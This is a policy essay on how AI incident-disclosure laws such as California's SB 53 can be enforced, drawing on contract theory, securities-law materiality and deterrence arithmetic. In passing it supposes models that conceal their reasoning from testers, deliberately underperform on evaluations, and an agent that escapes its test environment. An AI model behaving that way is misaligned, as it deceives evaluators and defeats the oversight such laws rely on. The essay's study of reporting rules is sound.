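Some gaps in current laws exist even though legislators foresaw the problem. California's legislators put theft of a model's weights on their list, but chose to cover it only when there is also death or injury. A short amendment would close that gap.

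Developers know the most about how models go wrong, but they may hesitate to help legislators write the list, because suggesting a clause can reveal information. Tirole mentions a model of insurance in which a customer gives up useful cover because asking for it would suggest that an accident is likely. A developer that proposed "the model concealed its reasoning from testers" as a reportable event would prompt legislators to ask whether this had already happened. Honest experts may also disagree about what belongs on the list. Tirole thinks that people reason by analogy with familiar situations when they face ones they cannot describe, and that they choose different analogies. An official who thinks of AI as ordinary software would list different events from one who thinks of it as a pathogen.

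### Does an open standard need proof?

Some companies will obey an open standard even if nobody could prove a breach, because their staff are conscientious or their lawyers are cautious. Vagueness may even make a nervous company report more than it has to. The second premise is therefore false, strictly speaking, but it is closer to the truth for a company that would rather stay silent, since that company will consider how likely the state is to prove a breach. A law that worked only on willing companies would still bring in useful information, though perhaps not about the worst incidents.

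Another objection is that proof is a matter of degree. *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design*, a draft by the legal scholars Robert Scott and George Triantis, calls a fact nonverifiable when proving it in court would cost more than the proof is worth to the parties. By this definition, a fact can become verifiable because litigation gets cheaper or because more depends on the fact. The draft also points out that commercial contracts are full of vague terms, although economic theory suggests that companies would avoid them.

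*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) explains why. Courts can rarely observe the fact that matters, so the parties prove it through proxies, which are facts that are easier to establish. In the laboratory example, a precise contract might demand 200 hours of testing by two named specialists. The parties would pay to work out that proxy before signing, and the laboratory could still satisfy it with 200 idle hours. A vague contract that demands "best efforts" leaves the choice of proxies until trial, when the lawyers know what happened and can pick the facts that best show it, such as the scripts that the testers ran or the warnings they ignored. As with Kaplow's rules and standards, the precise contract costs more to write but less to apply.

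This strengthens the case for a general disclosure duty. Nobody can say in advance which facts would show that a company treated a strange test result as important, but a lawyer with the company's records might find that it had called an emergency meeting and delayed a launch. Scott and Triantis add that the parties to a contract can change who has to prove what, and how convincingly. If this makes trials more cost-effective, vague terms become more attractive. Legislators can set these rules of proof for a disclosure duty without negotiating them with the companies.

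However, no one can choose proxies until there is a trial. In a commercial dispute, the customer generally knows that it got something worse than it paid for, and sues. A hidden incident has no such plaintiff, so the argument applies mainly to incidents that later come out.

The account has also been criticised as a description of how people write contracts. According to Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, theorists have long explained the choice between vague and precise terms as a balance of drafting costs against enforcement costs. Thomas objects that practising lawyers have hardly heard of this idea and that it ignores how negotiations usually go. Legislators bargain too, and their bargaining may shape a law more than any calculation of costs does. A vague clause may survive because each side expects to win the later argument about its meaning.

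### Who holds the proof?

The third premise holds for most facts about testing, but much less for events that affect someone outside the company, such as an intrusion that the victim can detect. Former employees, outside evaluators and cloud providers also have relevant information.

Hart and Moore assume that some actions are too complex to describe in a contract, and a judge in 1990 could often do nothing about that. The state can also increase the amount of proof by ordering a company to keep records, as the EU's duty to "keep track of, document, and report" does for serious incidents. If the company keeps a dated file on each evaluation, a document may settle a later dispute about what it knew. But the company still decides what to write in the file, and a careful manager can keep doubts out of it by raising them over the phone. Record-keeping therefore makes facts such as dates and scores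 easier to verify than opinions.

Even an official with full legal power to act on disclosures depends on the company for information. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. In a version of the model in Tirole's later article, a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent both look for a good project. Each either learns which project suits them best or learns nothing.

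Suppose the principal is a regulator that learns the facts in 20% of cases, and the agent is a company that independently learns them in 90%. Both are informed in 18% of cases, and the regulator then gets what it wants. In 72% of cases only the company is informed, and the regulator has to accept the company's recommendation or leave things as they are. If a good project is worth 100 to the public, a bad one 0, and doing nothing 30, the regulator should accept whenever the chance that the company's interests match the public's is above 30%. The company's recommendation then decides 72% of cases, although the regulator has all the formal power.

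The model also explains why regulators cannot simply ignore companies' advice. In Tirole's version, an agent has more reason to gather information when the principal is willing to follow its advice. If officials stopped a project every time a developer reported a doubt, developers would have less reason to investigate their doubts.

### How each kind of duty fails

Under specific duties, a company can stay silent about a danger that isn't on the list. But anyone can read the list, notice that it omits, say, a theft of model weights that injures no one, and campaign to add it. General duties cover that theft, a strange test result and perhaps a disagreement among staff, but it is hard to see when they fail. A year without reports may mean that nothing material happened or that companies read "material" narrowly, and the regulator cannot tell which. Critics will therefore find it easier to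 point out the flaws of a list, whichever kind of duty works better.

Specific duties can also change how companies spend their time. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. She spends more time preparing pupils for the test and less encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speech, which the test does not measure. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward only the task it can measure. Hart analyzes the private prison similarly, because its manager can work on useful savings as well as on savings that make the prison worse.

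If a state fines developers for late or incomplete reports on listed events, a safety team may focus on those reports and neglect unexpected results that aren't listed. How serious this is depends on whether the two kinds of work need the same people. A legal department can prepare a quarterly summary without taking an engineer away from testing for long. Some required reports also help with investigating unlisted problems, because a team that must describe the root cause of an incident has to look for it.

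A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, is more worrying. A heavy fine for late reporting gives the company one more reason not to investigate closely, and officials find it hard to measure investigation. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests that raising fines for late reports is a poor substitute for checking whether the company investigated.

### Could a clever mechanism replace proof?

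Eric Maskin and Tirole challenged the theory's foundations in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argued that if both parties know a fact, they can often write a contract that leads them to reveal it, even if no court can check it. Under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe future events in advance can do as well as parties who can.

In the laboratory contract, for example, the developer might be allowed to read the report and then either buy it for $100,000 or return it and pay nothing. The developer will buy a careful report, which is worth $200,000, and refuse a cursory one. The laboratory now makes $40,000 by being careful and loses $10,000 by being cursory, so it does careful work. No judge has to assess the report's quality, because the developer's choice reveals it.

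Hart describes a more elaborate version for the coal mine, whose costs the plant knows but cannot prove. Suppose the mine's manager announces a cost of $60 a ton. The plant can accept this or challenge it and claim that the true cost is $40. If the plant challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and is then offered $50 a ton. If her true cost is $40, she gains by selling at that price, but the sale shows that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If her true cost is $60, she refuses to sell at a loss, and the plant pays a fine for its false accusation. Both sides can foresee this, so the manager tells the truth from the start and nobody pays a fine.

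One weakness is that the parties can renegotiate afterwards. Suppose a careful test costs the laboratory $120,000 instead of $60,000, so it needs a price of perhaps $150,000. The developer can refuse a good report at that price and then offer half the report's value, $100,000. The laboratory would accept because it has already done the work, even though the offer is less than it spent. It foresees this and does not do the careful test. Tirole shows that in this kind of case, no contract can give the seller more than half of the value unless the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate, and courts may be unwilling to enforce such a promise.

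Hart replied that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no contract that used such a mechanism. He doubted that judges were the obstacle, since clever judges would have learned to enforce it by then, and concluded that people are not as rational as the theory requires. He also noted research showing that the mechanisms can break down if each party is even slightly unsure what the other knows.

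A simpler reply for disclosure law is that the regulator does not know the fact. A mechanism that lets the plant challenge the mine does not help an official who cannot tell a true announcement from a false one. Tirole adds that a mechanism can draw out a fact only if the fact still affects what somebody wants. Whether a model is dangerous affects future decisions about its release, so a mechanism might in principle reveal it. Whether the company was careful in a test last spring may no longer affect anyone's choices, in which case a court would need evidence of it.

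Maskin and Tirole's idea is more promising inside the company, where many employees see the same test results. Tirole remarks that a liar is easier to catch when more than two people know the truth. A law could use this principle by protecting or rewarding employees who contradict their employer's report. Such a law would be vulnerable to collusion, which Tirole says becomes easier when everyone has the same information. Employees who own shares in the company may all prefer to keep quiet.

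### A statute is not a contract

The theory of incomplete contracts is about two parties who agree on a text and can change it only together. A disclosure law is different, because the state writes it and can amend it without the company's consent. The state's courts also routinely fill gaps in its laws. If these powers are strong enough, gaps in the law's list of required disclosures may cause only a delay.

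Some of the AI rules are closer to contracts than this objection suggests. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and under SB 53 a large developer writes the safety framework that the state then holds it to. More importantly, two parts of the theory do not depend on agreement. Legislators find it as hard as businesses do to describe events that have not happened, and a judge finds it no easier to learn what happened inside a company when the state brings the case. The parts about bargaining and investment, such as the chef's choice, fit less well.

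Courts fill gaps in open standards more readily than gaps in lists. If a statute penalises a failure to report four kinds of incident, a judge will usually be reluctant to add a fifth, because the company had no warning. Under a general duty, the judge has to decide what counts. Tirole warns against expecting too much from judges, who may lack the background to understand a technical dispute or may not work hard enough at it. A case about whether a model deliberately underperformed would demand a great deal of both technical knowledge and effort.

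The state's real advantage over the power plant is that it can amend the law. Legislators can correct a list after an incident that the list missed, provided they hear about the incident. An amended duty also normally applies only to later events, so the company that exposed the gap has broken no law by keeping quiet. Legislators could delete the injury condition from California's category for stolen weights at any time, because they already know that weights can be stolen, but they cannot add a kind of failure that only a developer's staff have seen until somebody tells them about it.

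## What a regulator must prove: knowledge, materiality and omission

A general duty would require developers to report failures that only their own staff have seen. To enforce it, the state must prove that a developer broke it, often long after the event and using the developer's own records. US securities law is a useful guide to what such proof requires, because American courts have spent decades deciding which facts a company may not withhold from investors.

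### The elements of a breach

Suppose a statute requires developers to report promptly any information material to safety. A former employee then gives the attorney general an alarming test result that the company never reported. To win a case, the attorney general has to prove four things:

1. The information existed at the time.
2. The company knew it, or should have known it.
3. The information was material to safety.
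4. The company did not disclose it in time.

A dated file of test scores proves that the information existed. Proving that the company knew of the danger is harder, because a company knows things only through its staff. One engineer may have seen the odd result while another knew that the monitoring software was switched off that week, and neither could have recognised the danger alone. Under a "should have known" standard, the state can argue that a careful company would have put the two facts together, but it must then prove what careful companies do. It can also be hard to prove when the company knew, because the company may say that a result from April became alarming only when a second test confirmed it in June.

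The state has less to prove when the law lists the event that must be reported. If the law requires a report of any theft of model weights within five days of discovery, the state must show that the theft happened, that the company discovered it by a certain date and that no report arrived. It does not have to show that the theft was important. It still has to prove knowledge, because the deadline runs from discovery. Only duties tied to the calendar or to a public event remove that requirement. If a developer releases a model without the transparency report that California requires, the release date and the missing report are enough to prove the violation.

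Suppose the state has a 90% chance of proving that the information existed, 70% for knowledge, 60% for materiality and 80% for lateness. If these chances are independent, it proves all four about 30% of the time. For the listed theft, the state must prove only the event (90%), knowledge (70%) and lateness (95%), and it proves all three about 60% of the time. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a single email can prove both that managers knew about a result and thought it important.

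### When is a fact material?

The test of materiality in securities law comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). A company called National wanted to acquire TSC, and TSC's shareholders received a proxy statement, the document that informs shareholders before a vote. According to the facts before the Court, the statement reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal but omitted unfavourable information from the bank's later letter. It also omitted the positions that two of National's top executives held at TSC.

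The justices decided that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. They avoided a lower bar because managers might then "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A low bar could likewise overwhelm a small AI office with trivial information.

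To use this test in an AI law, legislators would have to replace the shareholder with another reader and say what that reader has to decide. A shareholder votes, buys or sells, while an official can ask a question, send an inspector, warn other companies or do nothing. Asking a question takes little effort, so a fact could be important to an official even if it would not justify stopping a model's release.

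In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court applied the materiality test to an event that might never happen. Combustion Engineering was interested in buying Basic, and representatives of the two companies began to meet in 1976. In three public statements in 1977 and 1978, Basic denied that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

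The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable the event is and how large its effects would be. Being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks about it may be material at an early stage, even if most such talks fail. The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks become material only once the companies agree in principle on price and structure. Basic's rule would have been clear for managers to follow, but the Court reasoned that a test in which one fact always decides materiality must cover too much or too little.

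The Court also suggested how to prove probability and magnitude. For probability, a judge or jury can look at board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the companies' leaders. For magnitude, they can look at the size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price. The evidence on probability is largely the company's own conduct, so a court could similarly ask whether a developer's board discussed a test result, hired outside experts to examine it or postponed a launch. But a careless developer that ignored the result would have done none of these things, so such evidence works best against companies that took the danger seriously.

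### Why a rare catastrophe is hard to weigh

Witnesses in a merger case can disagree about how likely the deal is and still agree that news of it is material. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and a buyer would pay $46, a gain of $26. News of the deal is worth about $2.60 a share if it has a 10% chance of going through and $7.80 if it has a 30% chance, and a shareholder would want to know in either case.

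Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help terrorists carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. One expert puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, so the expected number of deaths is 10 or 0.01. An official inquiry would cost $200,000 and halve the risk, and the government values preventing a death at $10 million. The inquiry is worth $50 million on the first estimate and $50,000 on the second, which is less than it costs. A reasonable official would therefore find the test result important or unimportant depending on which expert is right.

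A judge would have little basis for choosing between the two experts' estimates. Even if developers had already released 50 comparable models without such an attack, that record would hardly favour either estimate, because its probability would be 95% under the first and almost 100% under the second. Companies merge often enough for people to know roughly how often merger talks succeed, but nobody has a comparable record for attacks of this kind.

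If magnitude gets more weight, a lawyer could argue that almost any strange test result is material, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. If companies took that argument seriously, they would send the avalanche of trivial reports that the justices feared. California's SB 53 settles part of the question by setting a minimum harm in its definition of catastrophic risk, but it sets no minimum probability, since the risk need only be "foreseeable and material".

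Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by basing materiality on the company's own decisions instead of the absolute size of the risk. For example, they could treat a result as material if it would lead a reasonable developer to revise its risk assessment or add a safeguard. A court would still need expert evidence, but it would be about ordinary engineering practice. This test departs from *Basic*, but that decision covered only merger talks, and the Court expressly left open how to treat other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts.

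### Silence, half-truths and false statements

Courts also treat a company that says nothing differently from one that says something misleading. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

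Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The rule prohibits false statements of material fact and leaving out material facts needed to keep a company's statements from misleading investors. Moab argued that Macquarie had broken a separate SEC requirement, Item 303, to disclose known trends likely to have a material effect on its business, and that this was enough to support its claim.

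The justices unanimously disagreed. They distinguished a half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical information, from a pure omission, in which the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over half-truths but not over pure omissions, and a duty to disclose does not by itself make silence misleading.

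The decision leaves other forms of liability in place. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself, and investors can still sue if a breach of Item 303 makes the company's other statements misleading. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act also creates liability for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. Legislators can therefore penalise pure silence if they write the law that way. A general duty on AI developers would do so if it is an enforceable duty to report and not just a ban on deception.

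Even where pure silence is illegal, a violation is still harder to prove when a developer says nothing than when it makes a false claim. The state has to establish what the developer knew and why it mattered, without a published claim to compare with the facts. Suppose a company writes that staff review every alert from its monitoring software within a day, but its logs show that nobody opened 400 alerts in March. The logs contradict that claim, so the court does not first have to decide how much information a reasonable company would have volunteered.

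SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. California's lawsuit against OpenAI compares the company's public promises with its alleged conduct. Regular reports are useful even when they contain little news, because every required document gives the state more claims to check.

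Developers can respond by writing vaguely, since "We maintain robust monitoring" is much harder to disprove than a promise to review alerts within a day. The word "material" also limits the state's case. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view that a company's denial could make otherwise immaterial merger talks material, so a false statement about an insignificant fact does not break Rule 10b-5. Legislators who want published claims to be useful as evidence therefore need to specify what those claims must cover.

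### A materiality trigger in practice

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents combines a detailed reporting procedure with an open-ended trigger. The agency first issued guidance, in 2011 and 2018, on how its general disclosure rules applied to cyberattacks. In 2023 it adopted a rule that added a dedicated heading, Item 1.05, to Form 8-K, which public companies use to announce important events between regular reports. The SEC began implementing the rule in December 2023, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*.

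A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, not of discovering the attack. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Proposed Rules On Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures*, an analysis of the 2022 proposal, warned that the two moments may be hard to tell apart in practice. It added that new and sometimes different information can arrive rapidly during an attack, while the staff who could interpret it are busy responding. The proposal would have required companies to decide on materiality "as soon as reasonably practicable" after discovery. The final rule requires them to decide without unreasonable delay, but sets no fixed time limit.

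Some companies at first reported more under Item 1.05 than it required. Microsoft filed under it in January 2024, after hackers linked to the Russian state had entered the email accounts of some of its senior leaders. The company said that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations and that it had not yet determined whether the effect on its finances would be material. Several other companies also used the heading for incidents that they had not found to be material.

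In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had determined to be material. He suggested announcing any others under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for other events, because he was concerned that investors otherwise could not tell serious incidents from the rest. A vague standard had led some cautious companies to report too much, which made the filings less informative. Readers cannot tell from these filings how many other companies decided that an incident was immaterial and stayed silent.

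Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the cyber rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". They write that companies now disclose incidents much faster and in a more comparable form. They do not support this with a count of filings before and after the rule, so it is better read as informed opinion than measurement.

In May 2025 five associations of banks and financial firms petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. According to LexBlog, they argued, among other things, that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting requirements. SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on reforming the cybersecurity rules in January 2026. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), which the associations sent in April, refers back to their petition. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations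 offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that the associations want the SEC to return to the older "principles-based approach", under which companies can disclose material incidents without a dedicated heading. If the SEC keeps the rule, they want it to define "incident" by impact, as the banking regulators' own notification rule does, and to give legal protection to what companies disclose.

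These companies would rather have the general duty than the specific one. They may sincerely believe that a separate heading adds only paperwork and publicity, but a late or missing report is also easier to defend if the law sets no form or deadline.

The rule's future is uncertain. In September 2026, National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* named cybersecurity as a possible topic of a forthcoming SEC disclosure proposal. By November, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the agency appeared to be reviewing its non-financial disclosure rules line by line to make materiality the only standard.

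### What companies tell investors about AI

Strauss and colleagues also studied what companies file about AI without a dedicated heading. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. They extracted enough text from 7,440 of these to sort them by tone with a small language model, GPT-5 nano, which classified 4,952 (66.6%) as positive, 1,367 (18.4%) as negative and 1,121 (15.1%) as neutral.

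Most of the filings concerned commercial matters, such as licensing agreements, contracts for computing power and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies most often used Item 8.01, the voluntary heading. Strauss and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companies are unsure where AI news belongs or when it is important enough to require a filing. The largest technology companies made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

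These figures fit the view that companies volunteer good news and hold back bad news, but they do not prove it. A company with no serious AI incidents would also file mostly good news. To measure concealment, the researchers would need to compare the filings with a separate list of incidents, because the tone of the filings is a poor substitute. The study gives stronger evidence that an open standard has not produced regular information about AI safety.

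Strauss and colleagues propose a new AI item on Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05. Companies would report incidents that meaningfully affect their operations, customers, legal compliance or finances, such as a faulty model mispricing loans. They propose first publishing guidance with examples of material incidents. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, add that stories of a runaway superintelligence do not belong in corporate filings.

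This plan is sensible for commercial failures, but it would leave out many of the near misses that safety regulators care about. An AI agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage may have no effect on revenue, so a reasonable investor could ignore the escape even though a reasonable safety official would want to know how it happened. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the study appeared, so these filing duties did not apply to them. Strauss and colleagues propose changing the law so that private companies of that size have to report as public companies do.

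### Reasonable developers and honest opinions

Legislators must also decide whose judgment of materiality counts. An objective trigger requires a developer to report what a reasonable developer would think material, while a subjective trigger requires it to report what it considers material itself. The test in *TSC* is objective because it depends on a reasonable shareholder's judgment, not the managers'.

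If a disclosure duty has an objective trigger, a company cannot defend itself by saying it sincerely thought a result was trivial. But to prove a breach, the state needs evidence of how competent developers interpret such a result. This evidence may be hard to get, because there are only a few frontier developers and many of the people who know their practices work for them. If every laboratory ignores a certain warning sign, a company can also argue that a reasonable developer would have ignored it.

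A subjective trigger, which depends on what the company believed, lets the court avoid much of the science. If the head of a testing team wrote "this changes our whole risk assessment" and the company reported nothing, that message gives the state most of its case. Conduct can also show that an opinion was insincere, as when a company calls a result unimportant but doubled its security the same week. However, a company that honestly but foolishly believes its model is safe has nothing to report, and neither does a company whose managers never formed an opinion.

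A catch-all clause could rely on the developer's opinion, its reasonable judgment or both. The SEC's cyber rule combines them, because materiality is objective but the four-day period starts when the company itself determines that an incident is material. The state can therefore accuse a company of judging materiality wrongly or of taking too long to judge it, and each accusation requires different evidence.

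Legislators can make either trigger easier to enforce with a presumption, which treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court accepted a presumption that shareholders had relied on the market price, because requiring each one to prove reliance would have been unrealistic. An AI law could similarly presume that a developer knew what its own test records contained. The developer could then try to show that nobody had reason to open a particular file.

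Companies can also avoid knowledge on purpose. Courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. A developer that hired outside testers but didn't tell them about the one feature it was worried about would be doing much the same thing.

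The wilful blindness doctrine helps only a little with the fifth invented event, in which a firm decides not to run a test that might reveal a danger. If an email shows that managers expected a bad result and cancelled the test to avoid reporting it, the state has a good case. If they thought there was a 5% chance of a disastrous result, they did not believe in a high probability, so they were probably not wilfully blind. Materiality depends partly on the size of the harm, but under the *Global-Tech* test only the probability matters. A duty that covers what the company should have known avoids this gap, since a careful company would investigate a 5% chance of disaster.

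### Applying the triggers to two test events

In test event C, a low score and a few ambiguous passages in the transcripts suggest that a model may have held back on purpose. Under an objective trigger, the state can easily prove that the score and transcripts existed and that the testing team saw them. The dispute would be about materiality. The company's expert would testify that badly configured tests often produce low scores, and the state's expert would explain why these passages were unusual.

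The AI company could not win just by pointing to the uncertainty. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), one of the materiality decisions that Strauss and colleagues list, the Supreme Court rejected a cold remedy maker's argument that reports of users losing their sense of smell could not be material without statistically significant evidence. How the AI company used the score would also matter. If it relied on the low score to release the model with weaker safeguards, any reason to distrust the score would be important to an official. Its silence would be easier to justify if it had already planned to retest the model before deciding anything.

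Under a subjective trigger, whether the company had to disclose event C depends on what its staff concluded. The company has probably complied if the staff thought the result was inconclusive and ordered another test. It has probably broken the duty if they became convinced that the model was deceiving them, decided that this was material to safety and told nobody outside. The regulator might therefore learn of the result only after the second test, or never if the company did not run it.

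In event D, staff disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. An objective trigger works better here because the company can report the disagreement itself as a fact. The court only has to decide whether a reasonable developer would think the disagreement mattered, not which evaluators are right. It could consider how many people dissented, their expertise and whether they gave reasons.

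A subjective trigger raises the question of whose opinion counts as the company's. If the head of safety signs a decision that the model is below the threshold, that is presumably the developer's opinion, and the views of staff who disagree create no duty to disclose. Legislators could avoid this by naming the people whose opinions count, such as the leader of each evaluation team. Some reports would then reach the government over senior managers' objections, but companies might choose team leaders who are less likely to disagree with management.

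The state may have another route if the company has published its conclusion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if its lawyers advised the opposite, but it need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved. By analogy, "we believe the model is below the threshold" could be a half-truth if half of the evaluators disagreed, though probably not if only one recent recruit did.

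## When it pays a developer to stay silent

A company may risk saying nothing if it thinks the state could not prove a breach. Economists usually model this decision by assuming that an offender compares its gain from breaking the law with the penalty it expects to pay. Some developers would report anyway, out of conscience or caution. For the others, the model shows what a disclosure law needs to make reporting more profitable than silence.

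### The price of silence

Let B be the company's gain from silence, meaning the scrutiny, delay and embarrassment it avoids. Let d be the chance that the state finds out, v the chance that the state can then prove a breach, and F the penalty. On average, silence costs the company d × v × F, so a company that only compares costs will report if

d × v × F ≥ B

Suppose silence about an event is worth $200,000 to a large developer and the state has a 30% chance of finding out. The penalty is $1 million, the maximum for one violation under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). If the law lists the event and the state has a 90% chance of proving the breach, the company expects to pay 0.3 × 0.9 × $1 million, or $270,000. That is more than it gains from silence, so it reports. Under a general duty, the state must also prove that the event was material. If that cuts the chance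 of proof to 30%, the expected penalty falls to $90,000 and the company stays silent.

The smallest penalty that would persuade the company to report is the gain divided by both chances. That is about $741,000 for the listed event and $2.2 million under the general duty.

The 90% figure assumes an easy case, in which the company's own records show when it learned of the event. In the earlier example of stolen weights, the state's chance of proving every element was about 60%. At 60%, the expected penalty is only $180,000, so the company would hide even a listed event.

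The chance of detection depends partly on how many people know. If five employees know about an event and each has a 7% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others, the state has a 30% chance of hearing about it. If 20 employees know, the chance is 77%. The expected penalty under the general duty then rises to about $230,000, and the company reports. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, which should make each employee more likely to tell the authorities. But a company can lower the chance of detection by telling fewer people about the event.

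### Four listed events out of ten

Now suppose the company has ten dangerous events over several years, and the law lists only four of them. The company gains $200,000 from each event it hides, and the chances of detection and proof are the same as before. The table shows how many events it would report at different penalties.

| Penalty per violation | List of four events | General duty | List plus a catch-all clause |
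|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $2.5 million | 4 | 10 | 10 |

At California's maximum penalty, the incomplete list does better than the general duty, even though the general duty covers every event. The general duty does better when the penalty is above about $2.2 million, and neither works when it is below $741,000.

The results are so clear-cut because the company gains the same amount by hiding any event. Suppose instead that the gains range from $50,000 to $500,000 in steps of $50,000. With a penalty of $1 million, the company reports only one event under the general duty, the one it gains $50,000 by hiding. Under the list, it reports a listed event only if it gains less than $270,000 by hiding it, so it reports about two of the four listed events if they are typical of the ten. Under both duties, the company hides the events it gains most by hiding,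 and these probably include some of the most dangerous.

### How high the penalties go

California can charge a developer at most $1 million for each breach. Even if the state were certain to detect and prove every breach, the penalty would give a developer that weighs only the money no reason to report an event when reporting it would cost more than $1 million. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a report that cost it 2% of one day's revenue would cost more than the penalty.

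The $1 million is also a maximum, and the actual amount depends on the severity of the violation. SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations, so the attorney general might argue that failing to report an incident and publishing a misleading summary of it are two separate violations. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so F is zero for a smaller company unless some other law applies.

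An earlier California bill had much higher penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it capped them at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the caps would be $20 million and $60 million.

The EU's maximum fine is higher still. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. Under the same assumptions, its expected penalty for breaking a general duty would be $54 million, compared with $90,000 in California.

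This comparison makes the EU's penalties look stronger than they are, because the Commission has to set a proportionate fine and will rarely choose the maximum. It must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Judges may demand stronger evidence when more money is at stake. If California tripled its penalty but its courts became a third as likely to find a breach, the expected penalty would not change.

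In addition to paying the fine, a developer caught hiding an incident may lose the trust of customers, investors and officials, which could cost a large developer far more than $1 million. But a company may expect similar damage if it reports the incident. Keeping reports confidential reduces that damage. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, which lowers B and so makes a modest penalty more effective.

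### Too much disclosure as well as too little

So far the company has had two options, to report an event or to hide it. Under a general duty, it often has a long list of odd test results, from alarming to trivial, and must decide how far down the list to report. Calfee and Craswell modelled choices of this kind in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, and followed it with a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In one of their examples, a railway decides how much to spend on stopping sparks from setting fire to nearby fields, without knowing how much care a court will demand.

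Uncertainty can lead the railway to take too little care or too much. It may escape liability even if it is careless, which weakens its reason to take care. But each extra precaution also lowers its chance of having to pay anything, which can make it more careful than is worthwhile for society. Calfee and Craswell found that either effect can be the stronger one, even if courts are equally likely to err in each direction.

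Suppose each report costs a developer $10,000 to prepare and the fine is $1 million. If one more report would lower the chance of a fine by two percentage points, it saves the developer $20,000 on average, so the developer will send it even if the result is worthless to the regulator. If one more report would lower the chance by only half a point, it saves $5,000 on average, and the developer won't send it even if the result is worth $50,000 to the public.

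Economists often recommend setting a fine by dividing the harm from an offence by the chance of punishment. If silence about the remaining results would cost the public $200,000 and the company has a 20% chance of being fined, this rule gives a fine of $1 million. Calfee and Craswell showed that a fixed fine should instead depend on how much one more step toward compliance benefits the public and how much it lowers the chance of a fine. If one more report is worth $10,000 to the public and lowers that chance by two percentage points, the right fine is $500,000. A $1 million fine would make the company report too much. Calfee and Craswell add that the usual rule is correct when the offender has only two choices, so it still suits silence about a single event, such as a theft of model weights.

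If the penalty for a slight breach is large, companies that are unsure what the law requires will spend heavily to make sure they comply. Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty leads only to too little compliance if the penalty starts at zero and grows with the seriousness of the breach. California's penalty depends on severity, so if its courts fine minor omissions lightly, under-reporting is the more likely problem there.

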